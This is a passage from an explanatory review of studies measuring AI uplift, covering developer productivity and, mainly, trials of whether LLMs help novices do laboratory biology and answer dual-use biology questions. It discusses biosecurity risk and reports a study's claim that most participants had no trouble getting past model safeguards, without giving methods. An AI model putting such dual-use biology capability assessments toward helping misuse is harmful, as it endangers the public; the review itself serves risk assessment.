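Larger studies in 2026 compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI tools. None randomized access to AI, so early adopters and heavy users may have differed from their colleagues in other ways that affected their output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

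Many things changed at the company during that time, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with the output of coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and by more as their use accumulated. The main estimate was that, at the level of use in April 2026, developers produced 1.46 times as much as they would have without AI. Two alternative methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average gains of about 14% and 18% after adoption, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

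The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as automated review took over. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. That is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure would not capture slower damage.

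The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12%, not statistically significant, in older ones. The figure for older repositories fits METR's first result better than the overall average does. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

The amount of code developers write can grow much more than the amount of software they release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases.

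People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate all of these gains. Demirer and colleagues tried to guard against this by matching people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. Such timing would not as easily explain why the gains fall steeply from commits to releases, since the same developers produced both. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to the human work of reviewing and releasing code, which AI had sped up much less. They also found more new apps in most of four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new apps.

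This decline is a problem for attempts to infer research progress from the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, a standard economic model gives a total gain of

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

After allowing for complications, Kwa put the gain at about 2.5 times and noted that others at METR disagreed. The figure would be lower if AI code is long-winded. For example, if half of all the code now being merged were padding, the increase in useful code would be fourfold, and the formula would give a gain of 4^0.5 = 2 times. Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code rose about 17-fold. The same formula would predict roughly four times the output, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. Releases are a crude measure of output and research is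 a different kind of work, but the comparison suggests that the formula can greatly overestimate the gain.

OpenAI has data that bear more directly on whether AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examined how the company's researchers used coding agents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

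Those rates show rapid improvement, but they cannot show how much faster the research went, because OpenAI did not randomly withhold agents from some of its researchers. The speedup also depends on how long people spend checking the successes and repairing the failures. Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, so part of the rise since March could come from people learning which tasks agents do well. If people had instead begun giving them harder work, the agents could have improved even more than the figures suggest.

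## Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, LLMs answered virology questions better than most virologists, but neither those results nor the RAND and OpenAI studies showed whether AI could help a beginner do the physical laboratory work. That work depends partly on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. A beginner might therefore fail even with a perfect description of the procedure.

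Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, tested how much LLMs help people do laboratory work in biology in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 beginners access to a laboratory for eight weeks and let about half of them use LLMs. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the control group (6.6%). With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

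### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, smaller pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. None had worked in a biology laboratory before. The researchers randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five to use only the internet. Each worked alone on a common three-day procedure for getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein, and could try it twice.

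On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished all three days, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to AI would occur about 26% of the time. After the second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had finished. Laboratory tests confirmed the protein in samples from three people with AI and two without it.

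An expert gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably helped the weaker participants most and may have narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues considered the results consistent with uplift but said the study was too small to establish it.

In early sessions, Active Site watched volunteers work with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. The chatbot often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model seemed to solve this problem, but some users said its answers were so long that reading them slowed their work.

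Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift studies should describe in detail how people use AI rather than aim for statistical significance, because people and circumstances vary too much. They also recommended tasks that very few people can complete without AI, since an easy task leaves little room for improvement. Active Site instead built its trial around a formal significance test and recruited 15 times as many people.

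### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. It had 39 four-hour sessions. Two philanthropic funders and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, paid for it.

Participants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but half came from biological fields. About four fifths were undergraduates. They scored about 115 on average in a test of nonverbal reasoning, where the general average is 100. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

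The trial had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Micropipetting, or measuring tiny amounts of liquid accurately, was a warm-up. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production formed the "core sequence", which stood in for the main steps of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The primary outcome was success at all three, because someone who fails at any of them cannot make the virus.

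The trial used low-risk materials and a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers also kept the tasks separate, so nobody used the product of one task as the starting material for the next. This was safer, and it let participants who had failed at molecular cloning still attempt virus production. Participants could work on several tasks at once and try each as often as they liked.

The instructions gave a goal for each task but no method. Participants had to find a procedure, work out how to use the equipment and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Staff taught them only safety. The trial was meant to imitate a beginner learning without a teacher, so participants got no hints like those Los Alamos had given.

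The control group could use search engines, YouTube, scientific databases and online textbooks. They could read discussion forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask an expert. The researchers also blocked LLMs, including the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results. Both groups worked on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home.

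The LLM group had the same internet access and could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Hong and colleagues chose these companies because their models did best on biology benchmarks. At the start, the models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on August 7, with about two weeks left in the trial.

The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. In RAND's exercise, refusals may have hidden some of the models' capabilities. Running without classifiers reduced this problem, though a model may still refuse requests on its own.

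Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on using LLMs to give them a common starting point. The course covered general techniques, such as writing prompts and catching made-up answers, and avoided examples from the study's tasks.

### Random assignment and blinding

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the LLM group and 76 to the control group. The random numbers came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's public "randomness beacon", which publishes new numbers at fixed times. Active Site registered in advance which times it would use. Nobody could know the numbers beforehand or repeat the draw until it produced a convenient split, and an auditor can check the result. The statistician assigned people in the morning and afternoon sessions separately, only to make sure there were enough workbenches.

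Participants knew whether they had an LLM, but the people who judged their work did not. Each participant had a secret code for labelling samples and a nickname such as "Wise Wolf". Two couriers, who knew which group each participant was in but had no part in the assessment or analysis, collected the samples, mixed the two groups' samples together and passed them on in batches. Laboratory instruments supplied most of the measurements, which left less room for judgement than in RAND's or OpenAI's scoring.

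Hong and colleagues registered the design before participants began. They registered the detailed statistical plan after the trial started, but before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group.

### Results of the planned tests

The table below counts all participants in the groups they were assigned to. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions count as failures unless they had already finished a task.

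| Task | LLM group | Control group | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
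| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The interval for the core sequence is wide enough that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The LLM group did better at two of the three core tasks but worse at completing all three. Active Site explains that so few people completed all three that one or two lucky participants could change the result. In the control group, 9 people succeeded at virus production, and 5 of them also completed the other two tasks. In the LLM group, 14 succeeded at virus production, but only 4 of them completed the other two. If two more had done so, the LLM group would have been slightly ahead.

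The cell culture result is the best evidence in the table that AI helped: 53 of 77 participants succeeded with AI, against 42 of 76 without it. The result is close to the threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues first registered a different significance test, which in its simplest form would have given a p-value of about 0.04 here. They switched to Fisher's exact test because the original test is unreliable when there are very few successes, as in the core sequence. They made the change before they knew who was in which group, so it does not look like an attempt to influence the result.

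There are also reasons to be cautious about calling cell culture a near miss. The tests were one-sided, as planned, and a two-sided test would give a p-value nearly twice as high. Cell culture was also one of four secondary outcomes, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several, arguing that each task measured a separate skill. Such a correction, which OpenAI had been criticised for making, would leave the cell culture result well short of significance.

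Two other planned analyses favoured the LLM group on this task. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with LLMs and 62.5% without them (P = 0.025). This comparison excludes people after random assignment, which can introduce bias, although the two groups lost almost the same number. The average time to success was also shorter with LLMs, at 33 days compared with 39 (P = 0.02), counting everyone who failed as having taken the whole trial. The median number of attempts was three with LLMs and four without.

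### Analyses added afterwards

The rest of the evidence for a benefit comes mostly from analyses that Hong and colleagues added to get more information from the data. The main one is a Bayesian model that combines all five tasks and estimates each person's skill and each task's difficulty. It also assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, and estimates from the data how similar they are. This moves an estimate based on very few successes toward the average for the other tasks.

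The model's estimated risk ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, an advantage for AI, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Simple counting gives 0.79, an apparent disadvantage. For a hypothetical new task of the same general kind, the model's estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability that AI would help is about 86%.

If 10 in 100 beginners would succeed at a new task without AI, the model's best estimate is that about 14 would succeed with it, and the interval is about 7 to 26.

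It makes sense to use the results of all five tasks when the primary outcome depends on nine people. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and selected the statistical model from four candidates by how well each predicted held-out data. The other three gave broadly similar combined estimates. The larger uncertainty is whether AI affects the tasks similarly. Molecular cloning involves choosing the right pieces of DNA from their sequences, which the AI models did badly, while cell culture mostly involves following a procedure carefully. If the effects differ a lot, an average for a "typical" task is of little use for estimating the effect on any particular one.

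Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress, using a halfway milestone that the registered plan set for each task. LLM users reached the milestone more often in cell culture (75% against 65%), molecular cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%), and equally often in virus production (13% in both groups). None of these differences was statistically significant.

Because the milestones came fairly late in each task, the researchers then divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, counting the start of each task as its first step. A larger share of the LLM group than of the comparison group reached each step except the last one in molecular cloning. A second Bayesian model gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

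The count of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not independent. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a group that starts well will tend to lead at later steps too. The same people also did all the tasks. The probabilities from the model are a better guide, and they provide moderate evidence that LLMs helped beginners get started and make progress.

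Oddly, more people in the LLM group met the standard for success in virus production (18%) than reached the milestone (13%). The two used different measurements. Hong and colleagues had also lowered the standard for success after the trial, because the small amounts of material they supplied had made the original one unrealistic. They did so before learning who was in which group, so the change should not have favoured either group, but the success rate for this task partly depends on the standard they chose.

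### Why the trial had so little statistical power

The researchers had planned for many more successes. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed the rates shown here alongside the actual results.

| Task | Control group, assumed | Control group, actual | LLM group, assumed | LLM group, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
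| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| Core sequence | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

They wanted a 90% chance of detecting the assumed difference in the core sequence with a one-sided test. The sample-size formula is the same as for an ordinary trial, except that 1.645 and 1.28 replace 1.96 and 0.84:

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × [0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596] / (0.404 − 0.188)² ≈ 72 people per group.

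That is close to the researchers' figure of 75, so the sample was large enough for the trial they expected to run. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed outside forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The forecasters also expected much more success than there was.

The results do rule out the assumed effect. If 40.4% of people with LLMs could complete the core sequence, we would expect about 31 of the 77 to do so. The chance of four or fewer succeeding would be less than one in a hundred billion.

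The results do not rule out a much smaller effect, such as AI doubling a beginner's chances. If LLMs doubled the true success rate from 5% to 10%, between seven and eight of the 77 people in the LLM group would succeed on average, but chance would produce four or fewer successes about one time in nine. Four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 13%, and the control group's five are compatible with about 3% to 14%.

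With five successes in the control group, the LLM group would have needed 13 to reach statistical significance, a success rate of 17% and more than two and a half times the control group's. If nobody in the control group had succeeded, five successes with LLMs would have been enough. Very hard tasks, which Romero-Severson and colleagues recommended, can reduce the number of successes needed in this way, but they help only if AI enables a noticeable number of people to succeed.

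Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling them would raise the control group's 6.6% success rate to about 12.3%. These estimates look too high, because Fisher's exact test is stricter than usual when successes are rare. A rough calculation using that test gives about a one in four chance of detecting a doubling. A 90% chance of detecting one would take around 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as the trial had in each.

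Hopewell and colleagues' warning about power calculations made after a trial applies less here, because this calculation uses chosen effect sizes and takes only the control group's success rate from the results. The confidence interval, which extends to 2.62, leads to the same conclusion without the calculation.

### How participants used the models

People in the LLM group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their total use over the trial ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (short pieces of text). About 40% never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images and might have helped them see what had gone wrong.

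Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture, the only task with enough successes for this comparison. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence against the idea that more use simply leads to better results. The evidence is weak because the interval around the estimate also allows for a large benefit, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit. Scores on the nonverbal reasoning test predicted success, but prior experience with biology and LLMs did not. However, nobody in the trial had much laboratory experience.

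Between the second week and the last, LLM users became less confident that the models were helping them, while people in the control group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped. METR's software developers, by contrast, still overestimated AI's benefit after weeks of using it. Active Site's participants may have had clearer feedback, since a dead cell culture is an obvious failure. The LLM and control groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the LLM users' loss of confidence probably was not a reaction to the work in general.

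In exit surveys, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that video teaches manual technique better than text does. A beginner can copy how someone holds an instrument, or compare healthy cells on screen with their own, whereas an LLM has to describe them in words. This is plausible for cell culture. But the survey compared YouTube with each LLM separately, and the LLM group split its use among products from three companies, so the result does not show that YouTube helped that group more than all the LLMs together. The LLM group also spent more time with LLMs than with any single website.

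Cell culture seems to depend more on tacit knowledge than the other tasks do, and it was where LLM users had their clearest advantage. More than half of the control group succeeded at it without a teacher. Hong and colleagues say this was much more than they anticipated, although their power calculation had assumed almost exactly this rate. The result is evidence against the view that beginners can learn such techniques only from a mentor.

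*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak on behalf of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on inexperience to stop people from misusing biology, because basic laboratory skills may be enough for misuse. The trial partly supports this view. Beginners could learn individual techniques, but 94% of them failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even in a fully equipped laboratory.

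### Wrong advice as an alternative explanation

Molecular cloning was the only task in which LLM users succeeded less often than the control group. Much of its difficulty came before the physical work, when participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method of joining them. Hong and colleagues found that the models often got sequences and materials wrong. LLM users submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but took about as long to request the right ones.

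In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that makes wrong advice look even more important. In the trial's original data, 60 people in the LLM group had requested materials, and 56 of them had requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the laboratory bench.

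But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked participants' notebooks to see what they had used in their final attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. The other 29 made attempts that could have worked, and 12 of these people succeeded.

The success rate for the physical part of the task was therefore about

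12 / 29 ≈ 41%, instead of 12 / 56 ≈ 21%.

Why beginners fail matters for predicting what better models will do. A model that chooses the right materials would prevent failures caused by a model choosing the wrong ones, but a more knowledgeable model may not help much if beginners fail because they are clumsy. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts better.

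The 41% is probably an upper estimate for the whole group, as Rodriguez and colleagues partly acknowledge. The 31 people with the wrong materials or method might also have failed at the bench. Those who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, so correct advice might not have raised everyone else to the same success rate. These counts cover only the LLM group, so they don't show whether the many people who worked from a wrong plan would have made a better one without an LLM.

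### Limitations and the prospects for a repeat

The trial left out much of what a real attempt to make a virus would involve. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a continuous process. Molecular cloning was also simpler than it often is in practice. Hong and colleagues say that success in the trial does not show that someone could complete such a project independently. In other ways the trial was harder than real life, where a determined person could study at home, ask for help online and keep going for longer than eight weeks.

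The comparisons for individual tasks are less reliable than the one for the core sequence, because participants chose what to work on and had to finish some tasks before starting others. They could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, and more of the LLM group did so. Among people who had succeeded at cell culture, 26% of the LLM group and 21% of the control group succeeded at virus production, a ratio of about 1.2, compared with 1.54 among all participants. Limiting the comparison to these people means it is no longer randomized, but it suggests that some of the apparent benefit in virus production came from the LLM group's lead in cell culture.

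Four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasionally using AI, against the rules, and seven gave no answer. Leaving out the four did not change any conclusions.

Participants' skill with LLMs is a more serious limitation. Four hours of general training may not be enough to learn how to get good scientific advice from a model or notice its mistakes. The virology benchmarks use precise questions written by experts, but a beginner may not know what to ask. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, pointed out in an essay for METR (2026) that outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

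The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti proposed running such trials about every six months to check whether cheaper benchmarks are still accurate. Researchers could also plan a second trial more accurately because they now know the success rate for beginners.

Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the study, but no laboratory trial of beginners with 2026 models appears to have been published. The closest substitute is Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of the advice that older and newer models give. They expect that a trial with newer models could find a larger effect, but they did not have new beginners follow the advice in a laboratory. Such a test would be useful because participants in Bean and colleagues' medical study often failed to use correct answers that the models had given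 them.

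## Biology studies done on screen, and why they show larger effects

In February 2026, the month Active Site's results appeared, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect from LLMs of about the same age. The study tested novices on a computer instead of in a laboratory, using tasks that required "dual-use" knowledge, which can serve either research or misuse. Most of the researchers worked for SecureBio or for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

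The study had 57 participants and 210 tasks, drawn from eight benchmarks. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology worked through 206 of the tasks over two months. Most of these were multiple-choice questions with a limit of 90 minutes each. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. They usually did one each of the remaining four tasks: three coding tasks of up to five hours and a virology design task of up to 13 hours.

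People in the AI condition could use several models together, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. People in the control condition had ordinary web search with AI summaries turned off. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the 47 programmers, but the other ten alternated between the two conditions by a fixed rule. Alternating is weaker than random assignment because everyone can tell which condition comes next, although this weakness probably could not produce an effect as large as the one they found.

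### How large the effect was

Novices with LLMs did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. These are some of the average scores:

| Tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

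Zhang and colleagues' headline is that LLMs made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The number is actually an odds ratio, which compares right answers divided by wrong answers in the two conditions. After adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without LLMs, so the odds were 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and converting back gives an accuracy of

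0.219 / 1.219 ≈ 18%.

That agrees with the paper's adjusted figure of "over 17%". Novices with LLMs were therefore about three and a half times as accurate, and the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

The ratio is large partly because novices' accuracy was so low to begin with. If they had already answered half of the questions correctly, the same odds ratio would have raised their accuracy to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high, and even a perfect score would have been just twice as high.

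The baseline is low because the questions are hard and the marking is strict. On three of the benchmarks, participants had to pick every correct statement from a list and got no credit for a partly correct selection. Someone guessing at random about five statements would get all five right 3% of the time, and people with only the internet did little better than that on the virology test. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each selection was from the correct one, and people with LLMs were closer at every checkpoint, so the strict marking did not create their advantage.

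The 13-hour task is the exception, but it had several flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave all the human participants the research paper the task was based on, which left less for an LLM to add. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions. Only 15 people did the task, so its result is weak evidence that LLMs fail to help with long projects.

### Experts and models working alone

Four of the benchmarks had scores from experts who worked without LLMs, and novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three of them. The novices scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. On a test of molecular biology methods, experts scored 32.5% and the novices scored 25.3%.

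The novices had an advantage in this comparison because they had up to 90 minutes for each question, while experts had 15 to 30. Novices without LLMs gained little from the extra time, since their scores hardly changed as they worked, but experts might have used it better.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice as much as novices using LLMs. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the best model scored 60.5%, compared with 42.2% for novices using LLMs. Choosing the best model afterwards sets a high standard, because participants used a mixture of models. On the pathogen test, novices using LLMs scored almost exactly the same as the average model.

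Zhang and colleagues suggest that novices relied on the models too little. Most participants tried to check the answers, and those who deferred more tended to score higher. Checking helps only if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 49% of the time, and a novice accepts its answers on a random half of the questions and gets 5% of the rest right. The novice would score about 27%, close to what participants got on the molecular biology test.

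On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, novices with LLMs scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended questions. But the study used only 18 of the exam's questions, and five correct answers would give 27.8%, so the lead is about one question. Some participants had also found questions from the exam posted online.

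### Do the questions bear on weapons?

Scale Labs, the company's research arm, says the findings have real implications for public safety. Zhang and colleagues argue that a shortage of expertise has been one of the main barriers to biological weapons. Designing experiments and working out why they failed used to take years of training. If novices can now do some of this with an LLM, more people could attempt something harmful, even if the individual questions are harmless.

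A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, argues that most of the tasks were too benign to reveal much about weapons. It describes the long virology task as the only plausibly dual-use one, and that task gave the least clear result. The post also objects that 17% is still a low level of competence.

Experts scored only 22% on the virology test, so the objection about competence is weak. The claim that only one task was dual-use is also overstated, since one benchmark is specifically about working with human pathogens. Even so, a question about why an experiment failed covers a tiny part of a weapons project, and nobody knows how a higher score changes the chance that a whole project succeeds. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, also focuses on the gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and an estimate of real-world risk in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and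 Real-World Risk* (2026).

The critic's objection about safeguards is stronger. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce misuse. Benign questions would not have triggered many refusals anyway. When the researchers gave the long virology task to four models without human users, two refused most or all of the prompts. The 89.6% figure also comes from automatic labelling of participants' notes, and it includes anyone whose notes did not mention safeguards. The labels look doubtful, because they record LLM refusals for 22% of the control group, where nobody had an LLM.

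### Why the laboratory result was so much smaller

Active Site's laboratory trial scored people on whether they completed whole tasks, while Zhang and colleagues scored them on hundreds of separate questions. This difference makes the laboratory result much less precise. It also makes the ratios hard to compare, because more than half of the laboratory control group succeeded at cell culture, so the success rate with AI could not have been twice as high.

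Odds ratios allow a fairer comparison. If LLMs had multiplied the odds of success in the laboratory by 4.16, about 84% of the LLM group would have succeeded at cell culture, and about 17 people would have completed the core sequence. The actual figures were 69% and four people. Even at the low end of Zhang and colleagues' interval, about 12 people would have completed the sequence. The scoring therefore explains some of the difference between the headline results, but LLMs also helped less in the laboratory.

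The most common explanation is that answering questions is different from doing physical work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that LLMs may help much more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In molecular cloning, 17 of the 29 people in the LLM group who had a workable plan still failed.

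In the laboratory trial, LLMs seemed to help most with cell culture, which is largely manual, and not at all with molecular cloning, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA. This is the opposite of what we would expect if manual skill were the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the choice of DNA as purely computational, and 27 of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials got it wrong, so much of the failure in the trial began with work done on a screen. Working on a screen does not guarantee a large effect, since RAND's and OpenAI's studies of planning found only small differences, though with much older models.

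One important difference is that experts wrote the questions in Zhang and colleagues' study, describing each problem precisely and usually listing the possible answers. About 80% of participants with LLMs asked directly for an answer, for example by pasting in the question. A beginner in the laboratory had to notice a problem, work out which details mattered and describe them to the model.

This is a specific form of the idea that novices do not get all the help a model can give. The general idea cannot explain the gap by itself, because participants in the screen-based study also performed worse than the models and still gained a great deal. Some of these participants had experience evaluating and prompting LLMs, which may have helped, although experience with LLMs made no clear difference in the laboratory study.

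It is also uncertain how much the user's knowledge of biology matters. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents operate specialised biology software and gave them prompts with increasing biological detail. More detail helped on some tasks, but not reliably. The experiment had no human participants, so it cannot show whether an expert would do better over a long conversation, for instance by noticing and correcting mistakes.

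There is better evidence that novices struggle to recognise wrong answers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with LLMs and 35% without them. Participants using LLMs could also compare several models, so anyone who could reliably recognise the right answer should have beaten the best single model. On most benchmarks, they did not.

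The same weakness probably does more damage in a laboratory than on a benchmark, where a wrong answer affects only one question out of many. In the laboratory, a participant who chose the wrong DNA could not complete the rest of that task until they corrected the choice, and many never did.

The two studies may agree fairly well about this step. Novices with LLMs correctly answered 42% of the questions in LAB-Bench, which includes some on DNA sequences and molecular cloning. In the laboratory, 48% of the LLM users who requested materials arrived at a workable plan for molecular cloning. The tests are too different for this similarity to be strong evidence, but a beginner who gets more than half of such questions wrong would probably often choose the wrong materials.

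Time may matter too. The control group in the laboratory study had up to 156 hours to search the web, watch videos and try again, so the LLM users' early lead could have faded before the end. In the screen-based study, people without LLMs barely improved as they worked, which suggests that a few more hours would not have closed the gap on those questions, though nobody has tested whether eight weeks would.

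### Would better models close the gap?

If wrong advice caused much of the failure in the laboratory, better models should reduce it, and Rodriguez and colleagues' comparison of 2025 and 2026 models supports this prediction. When models make fewer errors, novices have fewer to spot, and models that respond well to badly written prompts partly make up for users not knowing what to ask. But the remaining errors could be harder for novices to notice.

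More capable models have already produced larger effects in on-screen studies. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a developer's trial in which the uplift ratio was 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) On-screen results cannot show whether effects in the laboratory would grow as quickly.

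Manual skill is less likely to improve in this way. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need different ways of using AI, such as augmented reality, which could overlay instructions on what a person sees. Models also still have trouble with judgement that comes from practice. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about laboratory procedures, found that models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence but worse on tasks that required tacit knowledge or a sense of which approach an expert would think best.

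Newer models do not always bring a large jump in biological ability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes it as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct step up. But for Active Site's result, the relevant comparison is with the models of mid-2025, and SecureBio did not test beginners doing laboratory work.

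Recent studies with human participants have not settled the matter. An AI developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study in which 20 people wrote laboratory procedures with one of two models, but nobody worked without AI, so the study could not measure uplift. A more informative laboratory trial would give some beginners a correct written plan at the start. If they succeeded much more often than beginners who had to get their plan from an LLM, the main obstacle would be bad advice. If most of them still failed, it would be a lack of manual skill.

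## How the results changed forecasts, risk estimates and policy arguments

Expectations for Active Site's laboratory trial were unusually well recorded. In August 2025 Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute about collecting predictions before anyone knew the results. Parry and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, to forecast what share of the beginners would complete all three core tasks.

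| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
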